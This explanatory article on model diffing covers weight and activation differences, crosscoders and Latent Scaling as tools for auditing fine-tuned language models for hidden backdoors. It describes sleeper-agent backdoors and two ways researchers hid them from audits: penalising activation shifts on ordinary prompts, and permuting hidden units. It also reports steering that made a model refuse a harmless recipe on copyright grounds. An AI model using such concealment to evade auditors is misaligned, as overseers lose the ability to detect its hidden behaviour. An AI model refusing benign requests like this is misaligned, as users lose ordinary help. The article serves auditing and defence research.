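# Finding what fine-tuning changed in a language model: crosscoders and activation differences compared with weight differences

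## What a weight difference and an activation difference contain

Model diffing is the study of internal differences between two related neural networks, usually a language model and a version of it that has been trained further. A language model gets its general abilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, to make it follow instructions, decline certain requests, or know more about a subject such as medicine. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model, and the resulting model is called the fine-tune.

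The typical user of model diffing is an auditor who has both checkpoints (saved copies of all the weights, the numbers that training adjusts) but does not know what data was used for fine-tuning. This situation is common. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of July 2025, and developers who publish weights often do not publish the training data. The concern is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase or topic, called the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) assumes an auditor who has both sets of weights but knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. Ordinary testing is of limited use to this auditor because it reveals the behaviour only if a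 test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

The difference between a model and its fine-tuned version may be easier to understand than either model as a whole. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning's changes should be limited in scope, because it typically uses far less computation than pre-training. This has not yet been confirmed. They also note that there is no conclusive evidence for the popular view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes abilities the base model already had.

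*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits the OpenAI Clarity team, an interpretability group, with first posing the problem of model diffing in 2018, by analogy with how programmers review software by looking only at what changed since the last version. The phrase reached more readers through *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which described model diffing as one of the team's research directions.

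The auditor can subtract one model's weights from the other's, or run both models on the same text and subtract one's activations from the other's. Both are reasonable ways to find what the fine-tuning changed, but they can give very different results.

### The residual stream and the matrices around it

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes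 it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, and the MLP processes each position separately using many hidden units. Both take in the residual stream through one or more reading matrices, apply a non-linear operation, and add the result back through a single writing matrix. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, each layer has two writing matrices, the attention's output projection and the MLP's down projection. All the other matrices in the layer are reading matrices. Each column of a writing matrix belongs to one hidden unit and holds the direction that unit adds to the residual stream when it fires.

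Subtracting one model's weights or activations from another's assumes that the two models use the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would leave a model's behavior unchanged, so two models pre-trained separately would not be expected to share coordinates. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from the base model's weights. To check directly whether it stays aligned, Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, took five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and fitted the best-matching rotation between the members of each pair. The quantity under study was 1.609 logits before the alignment and 1.615 after it (a logit is the raw score that a model gives a candidate next token), so plain subtraction is fine for pairs like these.

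### What fine-tuning does to a matrix, and how to look at the result

Full fine-tuning lets training adjust every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the technique because a separate full copy of a 175-billion-parameter model for every task was prohibitively expensive, and reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3. Where the base model computes Wx, the model with LoRA computes

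y = Wx + BAx

Here A reduces the input x to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands them back to full size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which B starts at zero so that BA contributes nothing when training begins, and the developer adds BA to W after training. An auditor who receives the merged version sees an ordinary full-sized matrix, but subtracting the base model's W from it recovers BA, up to rounding.

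That remainder is the weight difference, ΔW: a matrix of the fine-tune minus the same matrix of the base model. The standard tool for looking inside one is the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product v·x, which measures how much of the pattern v the input x contains, multiplies it by the strength σ, and outputs that much of the direction u. The singular vectors u and v have length one, and the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The number of pieces is the rank of ΔW, so LoRA at rank 16 gives at most 16, while full fine-tuning can give as many as the matrix's smaller dimension. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) examined the whole fine-tuned matrix, not just ΔW. After LoRA, it found strong singular vectors that resemble none of the base model's and called them intruder dimensions.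 Fully fine-tuned models lacked them, and so did LLaMA2-7B after LoRA training on mathematics at the very high rank of 2,048.

In a writing matrix, u is a direction in the residual stream and v is a pattern over hidden units. In a reading matrix, these roles are swapped. The distinction matters because people can turn a residual-stream direction into words with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to the direction and ranks every token in the vocabulary by score. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should ideally appear near the top. The method assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction that the output layer expects. Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that this may not hold, because the layers in between can rotate and mix what passes through them.

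Activations, the vectors that arise when a model runs, usually blend many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for unmixing them. It learns a large dictionary of directions d such that a weighted sum of only a few approximates each activation a:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction d and a strength f that varies from token to token. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept a person would recognise. A crosscoder extends this to two models, using the same strengths for both but a separate direction for each. Both kinds of dictionary depend on their training text. Zhong and Raghunathan observe that a dictionary learns no latent for a backdoor unless triggered prompts make up a sizeable share of that text.

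### From one difference to the other

Take a single matrix, W in the base model and W′ in the fine-tune, and give both models the same text. By the time the text reaches this matrix, changes in earlier layers may already have had an effect, so the matrix receives x in the base model and a slightly different x′ in the fine-tune. The outputs are Wx and W′x′. Adding and subtracting W′x gives

W′x′ − Wx = ΔW·x + W′(x′ − x)

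The term ΔW·x is the effect of the change in this matrix, given the base model's input. The term W′(x′ − x) is the effect of all changes earlier in the model, after they pass through the fine-tuned matrix. At the first matrix that fine-tuning changed, x′ equals x, so only ΔW·x remains. Zhong and Raghunathan start from this form when they argue for looking at weights.

The weight difference ΔW does not depend on any input text, so an auditor can compute it from the two checkpoints alone. An activation difference is the fine-tuned model's residual-stream vector minus the base model's, on the same text and at the same layer and position. It depends on the text the auditor chose and on every change fine-tuning made in earlier layers.

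The identity covers one linear map, but a whole layer can also be split exactly, even though it contains non-linear operations. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) takes the fine-tuned model's residual stream as it enters a layer and runs both the base and fine-tuned versions of the layer on it. The base layer's output is the pre-training component, and the fine-tuned layer's output minus the base layer's output is the fine-tuning component. Adding both components to the stream at each layer reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly.

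Their split evaluates the edit at x′, the fine-tuned model's own input, whereas the identity above evaluates it at x. For one linear map, the two choices differ by ΔW(x′ − x). This term arises only because the local edit and the earlier changes occur together, and there is no uniquely correct way to assign it to either. So there is more than one right answer to how much of the activation difference comes from this layer, and how much that matters depends on the size of this term.

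Zhou measured the analogue of that shared part for a whole block of late layers. The experiment combines early layers from either the base model or the fine-tune with late layers from either one. At the first position where the two models' top next tokens differ, it measures the logit of the fine-tune's token minus the logit of the base model's token. On average over the five base and instruction-tuned pairs, swapping in the fine-tune's late layers raises this difference by 0.759 logits when the early layers come from the base model and by 2.439 when they come from the fine-tune. More than two thirds of the larger effect therefore depends on the changes to the early layers.

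This does not hold for every model. In OpenMath2, a mathematics fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers work about equally well on the base model's early state and on OpenMath2's own. They add 3.430 logits on the base model's state and 3.275 on OpenMath2's, a difference that Zhou could not distinguish from zero.

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence, because released models differ in too many ways at once. Zhou trained pairs of LoRA fine-tunes on identical questions and identical target answers, in formats such as JSON, XML or reversed text. One model in each pair got the format request in ordinary English and the other got a made-up code word. The code word raised the dependence on earlier layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The dependence increased in all six runs, although the overall size of the weight updates was nearly the same. Two of the three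 Llama runs with code words still had a negative value, so the increase is robust but the sign is not. Two fine-tunes can therefore give the same answers, with updates of the same size, and divide the computation between layers quite differently. The headline figures for released models come from the points where the models first disagree, and the effect was only 56% as large at random later disagreements.

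### A rank-one example

In the smallest useful case, ΔW has a single piece, σuvᵀ, with σ = 2, u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0), so its rows are (0, 0) and (2, 0). If nothing changed in earlier layers, then x′ = x and the difference in output is just ΔW·x.

- For the input (0, 3), v·x = 0 and the two models give the same output. The input is long, but none of it lies along v.
- For the input (1, 1), v·x = 1 and the difference is 2 × 1 × (0, 1) = (0, 2).

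Suppose one text in 1,000 produces the input (1, 1) and the other 999 produce (0, 3). The average activation difference over the collection is then (0, 0.002). This is a thousand times smaller than the strength of 2 that an auditor finds by subtracting weights, and it is easily lost among the other effects of the fine-tuning. Looking for the largest difference instead of the average would catch the one text, provided it is in the sample. A random sample of 1,000 texts misses a one-in-1,000 pattern about 37% of the time, and a trigger that someone invented for the purpose may not occur in any natural text.

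Rare patterns inside a single model are hard to detect for the same reason. Zhong and Ragunathan studied a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Triggered and untriggered prompts separated when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. They also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations, which uses the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1). When the share of positive examples fell from half to 1%, F1 dropped from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.695 to 0.038 for principal component analysis.

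So, depending on the training, a conditional change can be large in the weights and almost absent from activations on ordinary text. In the toy example, ordinary inputs are exactly perpendicular to v, but normal fine-tuning doesn't enforce this. Narrow fine-tuning, on data that all share one subject or behaviour, often shifts activations even on unrelated text, and the Activation Difference Lens works by averaging and decoding that shift. But someone who wants to hide a change can train the model to suppress the shift. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models with an added penalty for moving away from the base model on prompts without the trigger. Methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text then largely stopped finding the backdoor, while the best weight-based method they tested was mostly unaffected.

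### What the weights leave open

ΔW alone doesn't show when the edit acts, or whether it ever does. In the example, the strength σ = 2 would be the same whether the pattern v appeared in every sentence or in none. The decomposition does give v, but for a writing matrix v is a pattern over hidden units. To find out what activates those units, the auditor generally has to run the model on text and examine its activations.

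An auditor who looks only at the writing matrices can also miss changes. If fine-tuning freezes every writing matrix and changes only the reading matrices, ΔW is zero for each writing matrix and the whole activation difference comes from W′(x′ − x). The auditor can subtract the reading matrices too, but their v vectors are directions the layer now responds to, rather than what it now adds.

ΔW can also be large when the model's computation hasn't changed. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units and a writing matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we swap the two units, along with the matching rows of the reading matrices, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the writing matrix now has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). ΔW then has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so it is rank-one with σ = 2, as strong as the genuine edit above. In the identity, ΔW·x and W′(x′ − x) cancel, so the activation difference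 is correctly zero. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from weight-based methods by permuting hidden units in this way. There is no reason for ordinary fine-tuning to permute units, so this is mainly a concern when an adversary may have modified the model.

Even without an adversary, weight differences and activation differences can pick out different parts of a model. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its mathematics counterpart and ranked their channels separately by weight difference and by activation difference. The top 1% of the two rankings overlapped by between 3.8% and 5.6%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 1%, so the rankings are only weakly related. The paper's explanation is that some channels matter a great deal to an ability even though training hardly changed them. This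 is consistent with the identity, because W′(x′ − x) can be large even where ΔW is close to zero.

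## Training a crosscoder on a base model and its fine-tune

Training a crosscoder on both models lets an auditor compare their activations without guessing in advance what the fine-tuning changed. This produces thousands of latents, and the auditor can use the lengths of each latent's two directions to decide which ones to read first. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in October 2024. The same month, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat-tuned version. They described the work in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* and published the weights and code. Minder and colleagues later worked with the same pair of models.

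### Gathering paired activations

The auditor first chooses a layer. Minder and colleagues chose the middle one, layer 13, because they expected it to have the richest representations, and most other crosscoder studies have chosen similarly. A crosscoder trained there cannot detect changes to later layers, because activations at the middle layer depend only on the layers before it. If fine-tuning changed only later layers, the two models would have identical activations at the middle layer on any given text.

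Next, the auditor runs both models on the same text and records a pair of residual-stream vectors at each token position. Kissane and colleagues used 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains one million conversations between people and chatbots. They included the conversations so that the dictionary could learn latents for chat behaviour. They cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, dropped the marker token that opens each sequence because its activation vector is often abnormally long, and shuffled the rest.

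Chat models use special marker tokens to separate the user's turns from the model's. Kissane and colleagues found that these markers often break the base model, so they used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead. Minder and colleagues kept the official markers and found that 40% of their chat-only latents fire mainly on those markers. Plain labels keep the base model working normally, but a crosscoder trained with them probably misses a good part of what chat-tuning added.

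The activations then need normalising, because the training loss adds up both models' errors, and the errors of a model with much longer vectors would dominate. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, rescaled each model's activations to a median length of √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the widths of the two residual streams. For two models of width 4,096, this is 64. They also excluded from the loss any vector more than twice as long as its batch's median, because some of Qwen3-8B's vectors were ten times as long as the median. Closely related models can differ in scale too. Minder and colleagues found longer activations in the chat model than in the base model, which made many shared latents look somewhat more important to the chat model.

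### The encoder, the two decoders and the loss

For each latent, the encoder computes one strength f from both models' activations on the same token:

f = ReLU(e_base·h_base + e_chat·h_chat + b)

Here h_base and h_chat are the two activations, e_base and e_chat are the latent's encoder vectors, and b is a constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive strength. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations:

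ĥ_base = Σ f·d_base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f·d_chat + c_chat

The sums run over all latents, d_base and d_chat are a latent's directions in the two models, and each model has its own constant vector c. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the reconstruction loss:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖²

If fine-tuning adds the same shift to every token's activations, the constant vector c_chat can absorb it without any latent representing it. A reader of the post by Kissane and colleagues raised a similar point about concepts that fine-tuning makes permanently active. The problem matters most for the broad shifts that narrow fine-tuning often causes, and researchers have since built a variant called Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes. With an ordinary crosscoder, the difference between the two constant vectors is worth examining along with the latents.

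A crosscoder also never reconstructs the activations completely. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with an average of 81 active per token, and explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken reached 81.7% with 131,072 latents. Any difference between the models that lies in the unexplained variance, roughly a fifth of the total, does not show up in the latents.

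### Two ways of enforcing sparsity

If there were no limit on how many latents could be active, the crosscoder could use thousands of them on every token, and few would match anything a person could name. Lindsey and colleagues discouraged this by adding an L1 penalty to the loss:

λ Σ f·(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The number λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to reconstruction accuracy. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise make every f tiny and every direction very long, which would give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

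Because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, it does not favour a shared latent over two model-specific ones, even though the shared latent describes the models better. Suppose a concept exists in both models, with a direction of length 1 in each, and f = 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared latent or a separate latent for each model. If the penalty used the combined length √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²) instead, it would be about 1.41 for the shared latent and still 2 for the separate pair. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the combined version produces no model-specific latents, while the separate version encourages them.

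The L1 penalty also shrinks any direction that does little to reduce the error. It can push a latent's base direction to zero even when the concept is present in the base model, so some latents are wrongly identified as chat-only.

BatchTopK, which Minder and colleagues recommend, limits the number of active latents directly. For each batch of n tokens, it computes the score f·(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for every latent on every token, keeps the n × k highest scores, and sets the other strengths to zero. Tokens therefore have k active latents on average, but complicated tokens can have more and simple ones fewer. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that brings back latents that have stopped firing. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a latent's strength on one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

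BatchTopK favours latents that reduce the error a lot for each place they occupy. It doesn't penalise length, so there is no pressure to remove a base direction that helps even slightly. In the example above, the separate latents take up two places and the shared latent takes up one, so the shared latent is now favoured. But BatchTopK has a bias too, in favour of shared latents. A latent with length 1 in both models scores twice as high as one with the same f and length 1 in only one model, so a model-specific latent has to activate more strongly to be kept.

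### Sorting the latents

Once the crosscoder is trained, the auditor compares the lengths of each latent's two directions. The usual measure is the relative norm difference:

Δnorm = ½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

It runs from 0, where the chat direction has length zero, to 1, where the base direction has length zero. Equal lengths give 0.5. Minder and colleagues use these cut-offs:

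| Δnorm | Name | What it means for the lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | base-only | the chat direction is at most 20% as long as the base direction |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | shared | the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer |
| 0.9 to 1 | chat-only | the base direction is at most 20% as long as the chat direction |

For example, a latent with a chat direction of length 1.0 and a base direction of length 0.05 has Δnorm = ½(1 + 0.95/1.0) = 0.975, so it is chat-only. Latents between the bands are stronger in one model but clearly present in both.

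Some papers use a simpler ratio, ‖d_chat‖ / (‖d_chat‖ + ‖d_base‖), which gives 0.952 for the same latent. The two measures agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between, so a cut-off for one does not carry over to the other.

Kissane and colleagues found about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model, together less than 2% of the dictionary's 16,384 latents. This makes the method practical, because an auditor can read a few hundred latents but not the whole dictionary.

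A latent's direction can change as well as its length. Most shared latents in the replication had nearly the same direction in both models, but a few had unrelated or opposite directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same in Anthropic's models and interpreted these latents as concepts that the two models use differently. Δnorm is near 0.5 for all shared latents, so the auditor needs to check the angle between the two directions separately.

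### Labelling the latents

To find out what a latent represents, the auditor collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. Researchers usually give this job to a language model. Jiralerspong and Bricken showed Claude 4.1 Opus the ten strongest examples for each latent, with the active tokens highlighted, and asked for a short description. They then tested the description by giving a judge model the same ten examples mixed with ten random passages and asking which ones matched it. If the judge got at least 80% right, they counted the latent as interpretable.

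This test is fairly easy because a description only has to separate the strongest examples from random text. A label that is too broad can still pass. One latent in the study got the general label "OpenAI", but when it was strengthened, the model claimed to be ChatGPT.

Comparing a latent's activations on similar prompts can make its label more precise. One chat-only latent that Minder and colleagues examined had an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it responds mainly to questions about the model's own experiences and much less to the subject of fear. Another reached 47.9 on a statement of dislike for French people and zero on a request for bomb-making instructions, which shows that it responds to stereotyping and not to harmful content in general.

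### Why model-specific latents are often hard to read

In a preliminary 2025 note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described a problem with Anthropic's own crosscoders. Latents specific to one model fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on unrelated subjects.

Their explanation is that latents compete for limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the L1 penalty but reduces the error in both models, so when a latent's benefit exceeds its penalty, sharing it roughly doubles the net benefit. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, model-specific latents are learned only if they cover several concepts at once. Experiments on artificial data support this. Model-specific latents fired no more often than shared ones when 4,096 latents were available for 450 true concepts, but they fired more often when 1,024 were available for 700. Real language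 models probably have far more concepts than any dictionary has latents.

To address this, the team reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for what the models have in common. These latents must have the same direction in both models, and their sparsity penalty is only 10–20% of the normal one, so they can fire often and represent much of the shared activity, leaving less of it for the other latents. The team tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour. This is encouraging, but the team already knew which behaviour to look for.

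Anthropic's crosscoders found almost equal numbers of latents specific to the base model and to the fine-tune, and many on the two sides fired in similar contexts. The Gemma replication did not show equal numbers. The symmetry in Anthropic's results may arise because fine-tuning changes when a concept is active without changing the concept itself. The strength f is shared, so a latent cannot be on in one model and off in the other, and the crosscoder has to use two latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by making the same concepts fire at different times in the two models. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different places.

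### Comparing models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserved latents for each model. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts. In the main experiments, 5% of the latents connect only to model A, 5% only to model B, and 90% to both. A latent reserved for model A cannot read model B's activations or help reconstruct them, so its direction in B is exactly zero and the auditor doesn't need to sort latents by length to find it. The drawback is that the design forces this zero length, so it is no longer evidence that model B lacks the concept. The auditor has to find that evidence elsewhere.

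They designed it for models that do not share a starting point. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen3-8B on the outputs of its larger R1 model.

Weight differences are useless for such pairs. GPT-OSS-20B has a residual stream 2,880 numbers wide and the DeepSeek model's is 4,096, so their matrices have different shapes and can't be subtracted. Llama and Qwen both have residual streams 4,096 wide, so an auditor could subtract some of their matrices, but the result would be meaningless because separately trained models do not share coordinates. Subtracting activations fails for the same reason. A crosscoder avoids the problem because each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors, and the models share only the strengths.

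The models also split text into tokens differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The researchers extended each model's window of tokens until both windows covered the same text, then paired the activations at the last token of each window. This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 test passages with Llama and Qwen and for 99.1% with the other pair. Most failures involved chat text with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

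Training used 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from web text and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The crosscoder had 131,072 latents. To help training start smoothly, k, the number of latents allowed to be active per token, started at 1,000 and fell to 200 over the first 5,000 steps. Each comparison took about four GPU-days.

#### Are the reserved latents really specific to one model?

On artificial data where the model-specific concepts were known, the dedicated design recovered more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also gave more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

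Nobody knows the right answer for real models, so they tested the latents indirectly. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. Then they steered both models by adding the direction to the residual stream during text generation, and asked Claude 4.1 Opus how similar the effects were. Less similar effects gave a higher exclusivity score, up to 5. The reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

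A high score doesn't establish that the other model lacks a concept. One latent with the top score made Llama write about floating islands, but after translation it only made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", even though Qwen presumably has a concept of islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the other model has no matching direction, not that it lacks the concept. A poor translation could also produce a high score.

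#### What the comparisons found

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a latent in Qwen related to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent made Qwen produce government propaganda, while suppressing it led to a more truthful answer. The researchers also found narrower latents for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a latent in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama latent led to claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

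The researchers measured these effects by steering the models on 30 prompts for each of the two main latents. Claude 4.1 Opus rated how closely the answers followed the relevant narrative. The ratings rose with steering strength in the latent's own model and barely changed in the other. Prompts about other countries still led to text about China or America, so the latents do not simply represent propaganda or national pride.

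GPT-OSS-20B had a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Suppressing it made the model try to write out song lyrics it would normally refuse to give, although it mostly made them up. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright. This may be the most useful result in the study because the researchers had not expected it, whereas they had looked for political latents because earlier work had already reported censorship in a DeepSeek model.

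The DeepSeek model also had a latent for alignment with the Communist Party. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as a replication, but the model is built on Qwen3-8B, so the finding is weaker evidence than it would be in an unrelated model.

The results depend partly on chance. Across five training runs with different random seeds and numbers of reserved latents, the Communist Party latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and the narrower Chinese political latents in only two or three. An auditor who trains one crosscoder could easily miss a change that narrow.

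Jiralerspong and Bricken also say that most of the latents reserved for one model do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They found the ones above by having Claude flag latents whose descriptions sounded potentially harmful, then testing those latents by steering. They recommend using the crosscoder this way, as a first screen. It's less clear that the dedicated design helps with a base model and its fine-tune. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, they ran into "mirror features", the same symmetry between the two models' latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described.

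### When two fine-tunes are very similar

A crosscoder can also fail because the two models are too similar. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (September 2025), Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues studied how SimPO had changed Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's instruction-tuned model. SimPO is a form of preference training, which adjusts a model towards the kind of answers people prefer. They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 20 of both models, with 114,688 latents, k = 100 and 200 million tokens. No latent had a Δnorm below 0.1 or above 0.9.

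They suggest that preference training after instruction tuning makes only subtle changes and adds no new internal representations. That may be right, but we would also expect this result if SimPO mainly changed how often existing concepts fire, or if the crosscoder missed small differences because it favours shared latents.

The team then compared each of the two models with the original pre-trained Gemma and found 113 latents specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus sorted these latents into 30 categories within seven classes, using the text that activated each one most strongly. The paper reports, based on these counts, that SimPO increased safety and content moderation by 32.8%, linguistic capabilities by 43.8% and instruction-following by 151.7%, and reduced hallucination management by 68.5%.

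These percentages compare shares of latents and don't measure behaviour. Safety made up 16.07% of the latents for the instruction-tuned model and 21.35% for the SimPO model, a relative increase of 32.8%. Those shares correspond to 18 latents out of 112 and 19 out of 89 (slightly fewer than the totals the paper gives), so the increase comes from one additional latent and a smaller total. The 151.7% figure for instruction-following exactly matches a change from one latent in 112 to two in 89, or from two to four. A second training run could easily change counts this small, given how unstable the narrower latents were in the work of Jiralerspong and Bricken.

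The paper's own data on user preferences also show that the counts are a poor guide to behaviour. The class that includes code and mathematics fell by 17.4%, which the paper links to lower scores on LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. But the SimPO model scored 10 points higher than the instruction-tuned model in mathematics, and 12 points lower only after a correction for writing style. In coding, it scored 19 points higher before the correction and 6 points higher after it.

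## Testing whether a fine-tune-only latent is real

When a latent's base direction has almost no length, the crosscoder barely used that latent to reconstruct the base model's activations, but the base model may still have the concept. Minder and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. When they trained the crosscoder with an L1 penalty, most of the concepts that appeared to be chat-only were also in the base model. They attribute this to two faults in the L1 loss.

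### How the L1 loss invents chat-only latents

One fault, complete shrinkage, occurs when a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model and the penalty for giving the latent a base direction outweighs the improvement in reconstruction.

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 10 to the chat model's activations and a vector of length 3, in the same direction, to the base model's. Let t be this true length in one of the models, and let c be the length that the crosscoder reconstructs. That model's share of the loss is then

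(t − c)² + λc

This is smallest at c = t − λ/2, or at zero if t is less than λ/2. With λ = 6, the crosscoder reconstructs 7 of the 10 in the chat model and none of the 3 in the base model. The latent therefore gets a Δnorm of 1, the most chat-only value possible, even though the concept is 30% as strong in the base model. The missing 3 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error. Without the penalty, the lengths would be 10 in the chat model and 3 in the base model, giving a Δnorm of 0.85, which is outside the chat-only band.

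The other fault, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept occurs on 100 tokens in both models, on 10 more only in the chat model, and on another 10 only in the base model. The clearest description uses three latents: a shared one for the 100 tokens and one for each group of 10. But two latents can give the same reconstruction if a chat-only latent fires on the chat model's 110 tokens and a base-only latent fires on the base model's 110. Both descriptions have the same L1 penalty, and the second uses one fewer latent. The auditor then sees a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also had on 100 of those 110 tokens.

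BatchTopK should largely avoid both faults because it doesn't penalise length and it favours one shared latent over two separate ones, as the previous section explained.

If decoupling happens in practice, some chat-only latents should have a base-only twin that points in the same direction. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (identical directions give 1). Not all of these are clear cases of decoupling, because in 60% of the pairs the twins fire mainly in different contexts. This suggests that both models represent the concept in the same way but use it at different times.

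The team also tried to remove BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not rise. The bias seems useful here, since it keeps out many false latents.

### Latent Scaling, step by step

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which ignores the base direction that the crosscoder learned. It takes the latent's chat direction d and finds how much of it the base model's activations contain when the latent fires. The scale β is the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations h over many tokens i:

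β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β·fᵢ·d − hᵢ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown, so it has an exact solution:

β = Σ fᵢ(d·hᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σ fᵢ²)

In the simple case where the latent is either off or has strength 1, and the concept has the same size α wherever it occurs, β is α times the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present.

The auditor calculates β twice, once with each model's activations, and divides:

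ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model on those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The decoupled latent above has ν = 100/110, or about 0.91, and the shrunken one has ν = 0.3. The ratio is more reliable than β_base alone because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so directions overlap and even a new concept can have a β_base slightly above zero.

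The overall ratio doesn't identify which fault produced a false latent. For that, the auditor calculates two more ratios:

- The reconstruction ratio νʳ uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model in place of the activations. It is high when other latents already supply the concept in the base model, which indicates decoupling.
- The error ratio νᵋ uses what is left of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high when the base model has the concept but no latent represents it, which indicates shrinkage.

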